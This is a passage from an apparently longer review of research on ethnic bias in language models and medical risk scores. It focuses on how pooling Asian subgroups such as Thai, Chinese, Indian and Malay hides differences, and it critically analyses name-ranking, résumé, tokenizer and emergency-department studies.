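The groups can overlap, so Asian, Southeast Asian and Vietnamese patients could all be in the collection. The groups also don't need names, because the collection can include any group that a sufficiently simple rule picks out from the data. But if a hospital records only "Asian", the guarantee covers Hmong patients only as far as other information in their records, such as language, identifies them.

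Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether every group does well enough, rather than whether all groups do equally well. They also make the burden of proof explicit. An "optimist" assumes that a system is adequate until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" requires proof that it is adequate for each group.

Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and the sample contains 25 Cambodian patients. Under their formulas, the optimist would reject the system only if it was correct for 13 or fewer patients, and the pessimist would accept it only if it was correct for at least 21. They would disagree about any result from 14 to 20. With 400 patients, they would disagree only if the observed accuracy was between about 66% and 74%. A finer split widens this range for every group it creates, so an evaluator who splits the category also has to decide whether to accept a system whose result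 falls within it.

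## Results from other models, languages and tasks

In other models and tasks, Chinese names often rank high, as they did in GPT-4o-mini. The low rank of Thai names is less consistent, and few studies have tested it. The two studies that compared the most models, 18 and 19, included no Thai group.

### Thai names in three models

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also gave their prompts to Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. It mostly refused to predict school math scores or the chance of becoming a CEO. When it answered the other two prompts, the averages were:

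| Group | Competition, boys | Competition, girls | Hourly pay, boys | Hourly pay, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 95.4 | 94.3 | $19.60 | $18.20 |
| White | 94.7 | 91.5 | $19.80 | $18.60 |
| Chinese | 91.1 | 93.2 | $18.10 | $18.20 |
| Hispanic | 88.7 | 87.1 | $18.70 | $17.70 |
| Thai | 84.5 | 84.7 | $17.20 | $16.50 |

Thai names came last in every column. Thai boys scored 10.2 points below White boys in the competition, and the model's suggested pay for them was 13% lower.

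With Llama 3.2, Chinese names no longer led. Chinese boys were 3.6 points behind White boys in the competition, and their suggested pay was lower than Hispanic boys'. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo conclude that the model favors White names over Chinese ones. That holds for pay, but in the competition it holds only for boys. White girls were 3.2 points behind White boys, which put them behind Chinese girls too. Across both genders, White names led Chinese names by about 1 point.

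The refusals make all these numbers less certain. If Llama answered more often for some names than for others, the averages cover an unrepresentative part of each group. The results table doesn't show how many names got an answer.

White first names also had a different effect in Llama. A White first name raised Thai boys' competition scores by 3.1 points but left them 7.1 points behind White boys, so most of the gap was associated with the surname. In GPT-4o-mini, boys with White first names and Thai surnames had scored about the same as White boys in school math.

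The 2026 follow-up contains the clearest counterexample to the low rank of Thai names. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo compared GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. They used the same method as before to make 5,000 full names for each of nine groups: Black, Chinese, Hispanic, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai and White.

The prompts were in English, Chinese and Thai, with names in the Latin alphabet. The Chinese and Thai prompts also had a second version, with every name written in Chinese characters or Thai letters. For each of these five combinations of language and script, both models predicted a math competition score and rated the person's authenticity. That makes 45,000 names × 5 combinations × 2 questions × 2 models, or 900,000 responses.

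In all five combinations, DeepSeek-V3 ranked Chinese names first in math and Russian names second. White, Hispanic and Black names always took the last three places, in that order, so Thai and Indian names ranked above White names. GPT-4o-mini consistently put Thai and Iranian names at or near the bottom.

Pooling the three Asian groups would hide less in DeepSeek's math predictions than in GPT-4o-mini's, because DeepSeek ranked all three above White names.

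Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo attribute the contrast partly to where each company is based, with the American model favoring White names and the Chinese model favoring Chinese ones. This is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. Company location also doesn't explain why DeepSeek ranked Russian names second, or why Llama 3.2, another American model, gave Indian boys the highest competition scores.

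### Changing the language and the script

To compare rankings, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of places that group $i$ moves between two rankings, and $n$ is the number of groups. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. With nine groups, the formula simplifies to $1 - \sum d_i^2/120$, so swapping two neighboring groups lowers the correlation by only about 0.02.

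The math rankings gave these correlations:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all ten pairs of conditions | 0.90 or higher |
| GPT-4o-mini, Latin-alphabet names in three prompt languages | 0.94 on average |
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese characters and Thai letters | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Latin alphabet and other scripts | 0.66 on average |

For GPT-4o-mini, the language of the prompt made little difference when the names stayed in the Latin alphabet, but changing the script of the names mattered much more. White names rose from third place to first in both of the other scripts. With a Thai prompt, Chinese names ranked first in the Latin alphabet and sixth in Thai letters. If the other groups had kept their order, that drop alone would have lowered the correlation between the two rankings to 0.75.

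Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo write that changing the script can produce "inversely correlated" rankings. Their math results don't support this, because an average correlation of 0.66 means the order stayed broadly similar.

The authenticity ratings changed more with language and script. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last of the nine groups in English and first when both the prompt and the names were in Thai script. With a Thai prompt, DeepSeek-V3 ranked Thai names fifth when they were written in Latin letters and first when they were written in Thai script, 6 points above the average for all groups.

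If one group moves from last place to first and the other eight keep their order, the correlation is still 0.40. The correlation can therefore be moderately high even when one group's rank reverses completely, so an evaluator worried about Thai users should look at the Thai rank directly.

With Thai prompts and Thai letters, GPT-4o-mini rated Thai names highest on authenticity but lowest on math ability. DeepSeek-V3 rated them above average on both.

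Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo use authenticity to measure warmth in the stereotype content model. This is questionable because a Thai name in Thai letters might get a high authenticity rating merely for looking like a genuine Thai name, which wouldn't show that the AI model associates Thai people with friendliness or good intentions.

### More intelligent, less likely to lead

The math predictions don't measure whether models also associate Asian names with weak leadership. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) inserted first names into 211 short self-introductions, which mentioned things such as enjoying quiet time at home. He then asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent or a leader.

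Each comparison used the same text twice, once with a White name and once with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. The result is the difference in the share of "yes" answers. These are some of the results for Asian names:

| Judgment | Average gap from White names | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +4.3 points | 17 of 19 | 4 |
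| Hireable | +3.0 points | 17 of 19 | 2 |
| Competent | −1.9 points | 16 of 19 | 1 |
| Self-disciplined | −3.1 points | 19 of 19 | 1 |
| Leader | −3.2 points | 17 of 19 | 2 |
| Confident | −3.6 points | 18 of 19 | 3 |
| Sociable | −4.0 points | 18 of 19 | 1 |

The combination of higher intelligence with lower leadership and confidence does resemble the bamboo ceiling, as Törnberg notes, but the effects are small. Only 31 of the 741 tests for Asian names were significant after correction for multiple testing. By comparison, rewriting a text in African American Vernacular English lowered the share of "yes" answers on professional tone by 77 points.

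The agreement between models is more impressive than the individual tests. If each model were equally likely to lean in either direction, independently of the others, 17 or more of the 19 would agree less than one time in a thousand. But the models were all tested on the same texts and names, so their results weren't independent. One unusual set of White names could have pushed many of them in the same direction.

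Some results also contradict the stereotype of Asian Americans as hard-working and docile. The models rated people with Asian names as less self-disciplined and less compliant than people with White names. Intelligence ratings were also higher for Arab names, by 3.8 points, and Hispanic names, by 3.6. Hispanic names had a leadership penalty too, of 2.3 points. Part of the pattern may therefore be a general response to names that aren't White.

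Törnberg's 40 "Asian" names are all Chinese, Japanese or Korean, such as Mei, Kenji and Minji. He chose them by how close they were, in a language model's numerical representation of text, to phrases such as "East Asian given names". None is distinctively Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese or Thai. The one clearly South Asian name in the experiment, Rajesh, is on the Arab list.

The leadership result therefore covers only East Asian names. It agrees with research on people, which finds that East Asians are under-represented in American leadership, but it can't show whether models treat South Asians differently, as one would expect from that research. If the 3.2-point penalty applied only to East Asian names, a sample matching the population shares of the six largest Asian American groups would show a penalty of about 1.4 points, which would be even harder to detect.

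An older study, *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024), split names much more finely. It used ten first names for each of 40 combinations of ethnicity and gender, with separate Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Thai groups. The study put the names into sentences with 730 descriptions and measured how unlikely each sentence was under a model, adjusting for names that made every sentence unlikely. It then flagged the groups for which a description fit unusually well.

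Their most detailed results come from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024:

| Group | Some of the flagged descriptions |
|---|---|
| Chinese women | good at math, very smart, quiet |
| Japanese women | shy, cute |
| Korean men | lack social skills, underemployed |
| Indian women | well educated, illiterate |
| Thai men | villager, bad driver |

A single Asian group would have mixed "very smart" with "villager". But the individual associations are weak evidence. With a 1% threshold and 40 groups, chance alone would flag at least one group for about a third of the descriptions, if the scores were independent and roughly bell-shaped, and only 20% of the descriptions had a flagged group. Some associations are surely real, such as "Hindu" with Indian names, but a surprising one could easily be noise.

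### Résumés without names

Removing names from résumés may not remove differences between groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in a Singapore setting, using résumés that suggested ethnicity only through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They compared Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian candidates, dividing each group into men and women.

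The study used one résumé written for each of 100 real job advertisements. Each résumé had 40 versions, with different personal details but the same work experience and qualifications. A Chinese version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and a Malay one might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque. The Indian versions all listed Tamil.

In one test, the models compared each version with the original résumé, which had no personal details. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The average win rates, with an added column for the three Asian groups together, were:

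| Type of occupation | Chinese | Malay | Indian | Average of the three | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Balanced | 64.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

All the rates are above 50% because personal details helped every group. In the balanced occupations, the pooled Asian average almost exactly matches the Caucasian rate, but the Chinese rate is 4 points higher than the Caucasian rate and the Indian rate is almost 3 points lower. This is the clearest example in these studies of a pooled average hiding a difference between groups. If the groups were weighted by Singapore's population, which is about three-quarters Chinese, the pooled average would be 63.4% and the models would seem to favor Asian applicants.

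The ranking of the eight groups was fairly consistent across models. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got values between 0.42 and 0.73. Chinese men had the best average rank. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably reduce the gaps between groups.

In a second test, the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Malay women had the lowest average rank. Even a small gap between groups can fail the four-fifths rule when the average rate is low. With Qwen3-8B, the average group reached the top score for 11.1% of jobs, and the best and worst groups were 3.6 points apart. If those two groups were equally far from the average, the impact ratio would be about 0.72, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.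 Mistral Small 3.2 had a larger gap of 8.5 points, but its average rate was 67.2%, so its ratio would be about 0.88 under the same assumption.

Malay and Indian applicants tend to rank low across models, but Qwen3-8B ranked Caucasian men lowest and GPT-5 mini ranked Caucasian women lowest.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to ethnicity. A robotics club could suggest technical skill, and volunteering at a mosque signals religion as well as ethnicity. Tan and colleagues addressed this by giving four models résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four. Its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 points in Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points in GPT-5 mini.

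This rules out hobbies as the whole explanation, but Mandarin may be useful at work in Singapore. Tan and colleagues excluded advertisements that required a particular language, though an employer could still prefer someone who speaks the language of many customers. A test with the same languages on every résumé and different names would better separate the effect of ethnicity from that of language.

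The résumé study's results match only part of GPT-4o-mini's ranking of students. The Chinese group did best in both, ahead of the Southeast Asian group. But Indian names scored close to White names with GPT-4o-mini, while Indian applicants in the résumé study did about as badly as Malay applicants. The résumés used Tamil and often Hindu markers, so they may not represent Indian applicants in general, let alone Indian Americans.

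### Asian and Indian faces

Models that interpret images show another difference between Asian subgroups. For *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated 18,360 pictures of people in 102 occupations, varying race, gender and clothing color while trying to keep the rest of the picture the same. They used separate categories for "Asian" and "Indian" but had none for Southeast Asian.

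Eight open models described each person. Choi and colleagues then scored each description for competence by measuring how close its meaning was to words such as "capable" and "intelligent". These were the comparisons between races:

| Comparison | Result in the eight models |
|---|---|
| Asian and Indian | Asian faces scored higher in all eight, significantly in seven |
| Indian and White | Indian faces scored lower in all eight, significantly in seven |
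| Asian and White | Asian faces scored significantly higher in two and lower in one |

The study reports test statistics but not the size of the differences, which can be estimated. Each comparison has 3,060 matched pairs, so dividing the t-statistic by the square root of 3,060 gives the average difference in standard deviations of the paired differences. The seven significant differences between Asian and Indian faces range from 0.07 to 0.24, and those between Indian and White faces range from 0.05 to 0.13. These effects are small, but the large sample made them easy to detect.

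Pooling Asian and Indian faces would have hidden some of these differences. Pixtral-12B, for example, scored Asian faces above White faces and Indian faces below them, so the two differences would partly cancel out. Warmth scores showed no stable pattern, with Asian faces scoring significantly lower than Indian faces in three models and significantly higher in four.

Choi and colleagues may have favored Asian faces by how they made the pictures. They started each scene with a picture of an Asian man in white clothes, then used an image generator to change his race, gender or clothing. Any distortion from editing would affect pictures of the other races more. That distortion can't explain why Indian faces scored below White ones, since both came from edited pictures. But the generator might also have changed the clothes or setting when asked for an "Indian" person, and the models could have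 responded to those changes.

### Which models these results cover

All of these findings come from models released in 2025 or earlier:

| Study | Models | Release years | Asian groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, Llama test | Llama 3.2 | 2024 | Chinese, Indian, Thai |
| Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, follow-up | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Chinese, Indian, Thai |
| Törnberg | 19, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2024–2025 | One group, all East Asian names |
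| Tan and colleagues | 18, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Chinese, Malay, Indian |
| Choi and colleagues | 8 open image models | 2023–2025 | Asian, Indian |

The results for Thai names come from the oldest language models in the table. The Malay results are the only ones for a Southeast Asian group in models from late 2025.

Newer models weren't consistently fairer in the résumé study. The average gap between the best and worst groups across Tan and colleagues' tests was 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 10.1 points for the later Gemini 3 Pro. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 7.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 6.3 for GPT-5.2.

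Vohra and Ravikiran's null result covers models from 2026, but it comes from a pooled Asian group. The résumés from Singapore show that a pooled Asian average can match the White average even when the groups within it differ.

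## What a name tells the model

Two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2, ranked Thai names last, but the rankings alone don't show why. The models could have learned a stereotype about Thai people, or they could be relying on average results for Thailand. They could also treat the name as a sign that a student is poor or was born abroad, or handle it badly because it is rare in their training text. These explanations predict different results for groups that the ranking experiments did not include, such as Filipino and Hmong Americans.

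### Stereotypes and national averages

Language models learn which words tend to appear together. If text about Thai people seldom mentions mathematicians, a model could make a lower math prediction for any name it recognizes as Thai, however common the name is. One result fits this explanation. When the prompt and the names were both in Thai script, GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names first on authenticity and last in math. If trouble reading Thai names were the cause, the model would more likely have rated them low on both. But DeepSeek-V3 ranked Thai names above White ones in math, so if stereotypes are the cause, the two models learned different ones.

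If the model relied on national averages, it would infer a nationality from the name and base its prediction on how students in that country perform. This could be fairly accurate for a student in Bangkok but misleading for one in California, because immigrants often differ greatly from the population they left, as Indian immigrants do in education.

Vietnamese and Filipino names would make a good test of which statistics a model relies on. In the 2022 round of PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, Vietnam's math average was close to that of the United States, while the Philippines' was much lower. But Filipino Americans are much more likely to have a degree than Vietnamese immigrants. A model that relied on home-country averages would rank Vietnamese names above Filipino ones, while one that relied on American statistics might do the opposite.

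### Social class

A surname can also suggest how rich a family is, especially in Thailand, where a 1913 law requires every family to have its own surname. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Algorithmic Inheritance*, tested whether this affects GPT-4o-mini's judgments. They gave it 50 Thai surnames from Forbes lists of the country's richest people, 50 that were given by kings or belonged to relatives of the royal family, and 50 common ones. The model rated each surname from 0 to 10 on qualities such as intelligence and on decisions such as whether to shortlist the person for an executive job.

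Royal surnames scored 0.66 points higher on intelligence than common ones, and rich surnames 0.62 points higher. Both differences are almost one standard deviation of the Thai ratings, so class clearly affects how this model judges Thai names. The effect on decisions was smaller. Royal surnames raised the executive-hiring rating by only 0.14 points. In Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's experiment, Thai boys scored 1.6 points lower than White boys on the CEO rating, which also ran from 0 to 10. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but the class differences between Thai surnames look too small to explain the gap between nationalities.

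The choice of names probably also weakens the class explanation. Some of Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's names come from competition delegates, who tend to have wealthier families. A Thai surname can be a stronger sign of class than a Chinese one, because millions of people of every class are named Wang. If the model recognized some of the Thai families as well-off, the sampling should have raised Thai scores relative to Chinese ones.

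Class could still matter if the model assumes that Thai students in general are poor. To test that, an evaluator would have to state the family's circumstances in the prompt.

### Perceived foreign birth

Some people treat an unfamiliar name as evidence that someone isn't American. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo quote social media users who saw the names of the US team at the International Math Olympiad and argued over whether its members were American. Claire Jean Kim calls this civic ostracism. It can also lower people's earnings. A Swedish study that Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite found that immigrants who changed their foreign surnames to Swedish-sounding or neutral ones earned 26% more than those who kept them, although people who change their names may differ in other ways.

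A model that made the same assumption might expect a student to have weaker English or less experience of American schools. It should then give low scores to every group with foreign-sounding names, but the math results don't fit this prediction. GPT-4o-mini ranked Chinese names first, and DeepSeek-V3 ranked Russian names second. GPT-4o-mini also still ranked Thai names last in math when the prompt was in Thai, where a Thai name isn't foreign. A Western first name didn't consistently help either, since it mostly moved scores toward the White average.

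Foreignness is a more natural explanation for low leadership ratings, such as the ones Törnberg found for East Asian names. Among Cao and Zhang's MBA students, East Asians were at a disadvantage in leadership nominations only if they were born outside the US. A model that learned from similar judgments could penalize a name because it suggests foreign birth. If so, the penalty should shrink when the prompt says that the person grew up in Ohio.

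### How tokenizers split names

A language model doesn't receive a name as a string of letters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments, and the model has a learned list of numbers for each token. Many developers build the set of possible tokens by a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with single characters or bytes.
2. Find the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often in a large sample of text, and merge them into a new token.
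3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which is often more than 100,000 tokens.

Names that occur often in the text sample used to build a tokenizer tend to become single tokens, while rare names stay in pieces. The result varies by tokenizer. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy".

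Wang and Patel are short and common, so many tokenizers probably keep them whole. To illustrate, a tokenizer might split a Thai surname such as Khandhawit into "Kh", "and", "haw" and "it". These fragments appear mostly in unrelated words in the training data, and the model has few examples from which to learn what they mean together. Thailand's surname law adds to the problem because a family choosing a new surname has to avoid all the existing ones. Few people therefore share each surname, and new surnames tend to be long.

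Rarity could lower Thai scores in two ways. The model might give low scores to any name that is rare in its training data. Or it might have learned nothing about the particular name but classify it as Thai from the spelling and rely on its associations with Thai people in general, much like partial pooling. In the second case, rarity would lower a name's score only if those associations were unfavorable.

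### Whether rarity lowers scores

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) provided the best-known early evidence in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, a study of 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models of that period. BERT's tokenizer kept 62% of White men's names whole, compared with 33% of Asian men's and 22% of Asian women's.

That gap is hard to find in newer tokenizers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested 12 of them on almost 500,000 first names from Florida voter records. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 46.4% of Asian and Pacific Islander names were kept whole by at least one tokenizer, compared with 47.2% of White names and 17.6% of Black names. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of being kept whole were 1.55 times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander names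 as for White ones. One reason may be that some Asian first names, such as An and Long, are ordinary English words. But "Asian and Pacific Islander" is another pooled category, and it could easily combine short Chinese and Vietnamese names with much longer Thai ones. The study didn't include surnames.

Models seem to process rare names differently from common ones. Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and compared the models' internal representations of it. The representations of rare names varied less from sentence to sentence, which means the surrounding words affected them less. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted to the few contexts in which those names appeared in training. They based this partly on how much a name's representation changed between a model's layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported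 a bug in the code for that measurement, and after he fixed it, the correlation with name frequency was no longer significant. The erratum doesn't affect the result about surrounding words.

Whether rare names get worse treatment is much less clear. In BERT, rarer minority names were less closely associated with pleasant words when the test used lists of 25 words, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. With lists of eight words, the correlation was −0.02. In GPT-2, it was close to zero with both list lengths. An and Rudinger later tested 686 names in questions about everyday social situations. Ethnicity affected the models' mistakes among names with the same number of tokens, and the number of tokens affected them among names of the same ethnicity and gender. Their method detects whether a model treats two sets of names differently, but not which set it treats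 better.

The most careful test so far is probably Nayeem and Rafiei's comparison of matched names. Each pair had a single-token name and a name of two or three tokens, similar in frequency, length, and the race and gender they suggested. Averaged over three small models, single-token names shifted about 2 to 3 percentage points of internal probability toward favorable words in prompts about fellowships, hiring and loans. In medical prompts they shifted it toward words such as "worried", so the shift didn't always favor single-token names. The effect also changed before the models produced an answer, and it reversed for hiring and medical prompts. A rare name may therefore affect the model's internal processing without lowering the final score.

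In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small models which of two American first names better fit a sentence. More popular names had an advantage in all five models for which the paper reports estimates, but the number of tokens in a name made no visible difference. This is weak evidence about Thai surnames, because every name tested was among the 500 most popular for its gender in the 1980s or 2010s.

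More relevant evidence comes from Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini rated royal and rich Thai surnames as less common than ordinary ones, but rated people with those surnames as more intelligent. The researchers also changed one character in each surname to make a similar-sounding variant, which should be rarer still. Misspelled royal surnames scored half a point higher on intelligence than ordinary surnames. But misspelled rich surnames scored lower than ordinary ones on leadership and entry-level hiring, so an unfamiliar spelling may carry some penalty.

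DeepSeek-V3's math ranking is also evidence against rarity as the main cause. The model ranked White names below Thai ones, although White American names are surely more common in its training text. Rarity probably affects how models process Thai names, but some further association seems necessary to explain their low rank.

### Whom the name lists represent

Thai names are an odd choice to represent Southeast Asian Americans, since there are far more Filipino and Vietnamese Americans than Thai Americans. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo chose groups whose names people and models can classify reliably. This is sensible for an experiment about names, but it excludes communities whose names are ambiguous.

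Filipino names are the hardest case. Because many are Spanish, a model may read Maria Santos as Hispanic and score a Filipino student with that name as it would a Hispanic student. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 900 first names from 30 countries and found evidence of this problem. The models strongly presumed a Korean or Indian culture from names, but barely presumed a Philippine one. A test that changes only the name may therefore be unable to measure bias against Filipinos.

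The experiment had no Hmong names either. Common Hmong surnames such as Yang and Lee are short and also belong to many Chinese, Korean or White Americans. If Thai names rank low because they are long and rare, Hmong names should rank much higher. If the cause is a stereotype about Southeast Asians, the ranking of Hmong names would depend on whether the model recognized them as Hmong.

Chinese and Indian names have similar gaps in coverage. The experiment included no Korean or Japanese names. Pakistani and Bangladeshi names often signal that a family is Muslim, so results for mostly Hindu Indian names may not apply to them. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), a benchmark for nationality bias, does include Bangladeshi, Burmese, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean names, but coverage across sources is uneven. The website that supplied names for *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable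 in Large Language Models* (2025) had none from Bangladesh, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to generate some. A model will probably list names it already knows well, so the list is a poor test of how models treat unfamiliar names.

Competition rosters cause another problem besides class. Results pages list delegates' names next to their medals, so a model may have seen some of the surnames mainly in connection with math or music. Even one well-known person can change what a model associates with a name. In Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord's *You are grounded!* (2020), older models completed "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, often negatively, apparently because of Donald Trump. Thai surnames that belong to a single family are especially vulnerable to this effect.

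Many Asian Americans use an English first name, so fully Thai or Chinese names are also unrepresentative of them. Chehbouni and colleagues used surnames for their Asian groups for this reason. Native speakers who check that a name is typical of Thailand may screen out the names of Thai Americans born in Los Angeles. The mixed names in Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's experiment, with a White first name and an Asian surname, are probably closer to those of many US-born students than the names used for the main ranking.

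### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary each possible cause separately. The explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | Names that would score low | What would shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype about the group | Common and rare names of the same nationality | Student work, if anything |
| Averages for the country | In math, Thai and Filipino names but not Vietnamese ones | Stating US birth |
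| Social class | Names that suggest a poor family | Stating the parents' jobs |
| Perceived foreign birth | Foreign-sounding names from any country | Stating US birth or using an English first name |
| Rarity | Long, rare names from any country | Matching on frequency and token count |

The experiment would need names from several groups in each region, such as Chinese, Korean and Japanese names from East Asia; Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi names from South Asia; and Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino and Hmong names from Southeast Asia. It should also include long Greek or Polish surnames, which are rare in American text but which most people would read as White. If these scored as badly as equally rare Thai surnames, rarity would be a good explanation for the low scores.

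Matching names by frequency across nationalities is difficult because nearly all Thai surnames are rare and the best-known Chinese ones are common. Researchers could compare Thai surnames with rare Chinese and long South Indian ones, and Wang with Nguyen, a very common Vietnamese surname. They should also compare rare and common names within each nationality. To isolate the effect of tokenization, they could pair equally common names that have different token counts, as Nayeem and Rafiei did, but they would have to match token counts separately for each model. They should measure name frequency in the training text where it is public, since a name's frequency among Florida voters is only a rough guide to how often it appears in a model's training text.

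Each prompt would describe one student. Some prompts would state that the student was born in the United States, some that the student had recently arrived, and some neither. Half would also state the parents' jobs. One reason to state these facts as well as vary names comes from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, in which Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of indicating a user's background in seven models and found that the choice could change the conclusions about bias. For Filipino students, some prompts should state their ethnicity, because the surname may not convey it.

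Most prompts would include real student work that teachers had already graded, with weak, average and strong examples. Comparing the model's grades with the teachers' would show whether it was less accurate for some names. The remaining prompts would include no work, to show how much of the name effect disappears once the model has something to grade. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study, the intelligence advantage of royal Thai surnames fell from 0.66 points to 0.09 when every profile had weak qualifications, and was no longer significant when every profile had strong ones. Names may matter little when the work is strong, so average work is probably the most informative.

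For the prompts with student work, the analysis could use the model

$$\text{score} = \alpha_g + \beta \log f + \kappa k + \delta_g b + \lambda_g c + \theta q + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the remaining difference for nationality $g$, $f$ is the name's frequency, and $k$ is its number of tokens. The variables $b$ and $c$ record the prompt's information about birthplace and class, and $q$ is the teacher's grade. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for repeated first names and surnames.

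Birthplace and class can explain the gap between Thai and White students only if their effects vary by nationality. If stating US birth raised every student's score by 2 points, the gap would not change. Perceived foreign birth explains the gap only to the extent that $\delta_g$ is larger for Thai students than for White students. A gap that remained after all of these controls would suggest stereotypes, although some unmeasured property of the names could also cause it.

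The evaluation would need relatively few prompts. Ten nationalities with 100 names each, three statements about birthplace, two about class and four levels of student work (including none) make 24,000 prompts per model, compared with 450,000 in Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's follow-up. If first names, surnames and their combinations each shift scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier, 100 names per nationality with no first name or surname repeated would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.4 points between two nationalities. Hmong Americans have too few different surnames to avoid repeats, so the estimate for them would be less precise.

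## Medical risk scores and health information

Medical risk scores can be checked against what later happens to patients. If a score gives a patient a 10% chance of a heart attack, the records eventually show whether the patient had one. This is a stronger test than one based on student work would be, because a teacher's grade is only one person's judgment and couldn't fully settle which of a model's scores were right. Patients also usually report their own ethnicity, so evaluators don't need lists of names.

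Evaluations of medical models often pool Asian patients. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (October 2026) reported accuracy for its 225 Asian patients as a single group, which would be too small to split reliably.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, carried out the founding study of what such pooling hides. They used records of 418,000 visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. When patients registered, they could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". This produced 26 detailed groups within four broad ones (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). The Asian groups were small:

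| Group | Patients | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, nothing more specific | 4,997 | 7,215 |
| Chinese | 4,027 | 7,271 |
| Indian | 859 | 1,549 |
| Southeast Asian | 828 | 1,512 |
| Korean | 500 | 774 |

About 45% of the Asian patients gave no subgroup, and Movva and colleagues counted them as a separate group. The data have no Filipino or Vietnamese group.

The study tested five risk scores. Two, NEWS and CART, are simple formulas that use vital signs and age to identify patients who may be getting worse. Movva and colleagues trained the other three using 64 facts about each patient, not including race. One predicted admission to the hospital (about 45% of visits), another predicted intensive care within 12 hours or death in the hospital (6%), and the third predicted a return to the emergency department within three days (3%).

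They measured performance in four ways:

- AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it
- AUPRC, roughly the share of flagged patients who do have the outcome, averaged over different cutoffs for flagging
- the false positive rate
- the false negative rate.

The trained models were evaluated on three outcomes with four metrics, giving 12 combinations. On six of these, at least one Asian subgroup differed significantly from Asian patients overall, after a Bonferroni correction for 312 comparisons. Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often the outliers. The count was nine for Black and Hispanic patients and ten for White patients. Fewer differences were therefore detected within the Asian category than within the others, but it also had the fewest patients.

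For their main result, Movva and colleagues compared the standard deviation of each metric across the four broad groups with the average standard deviation across the detailed groups inside each one. The variation within broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations, and in some cases more than twice as large.

Estimates for small groups are noisier, which could make those groups look more varied than they are. Movva and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones, and the result held. But the 9-of-12 figure averages over all four broad groups, so it isn't a finding about Asian patients in particular.

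### Why the scores worked better for some groups

Movva and colleagues tested whether group size explained the differences between groups, since a model might learn less about groups with few patients. Group size had no significant correlation with any of the four metrics for admissions or critical outcomes, and it correlated significantly with only two of them for return visits.

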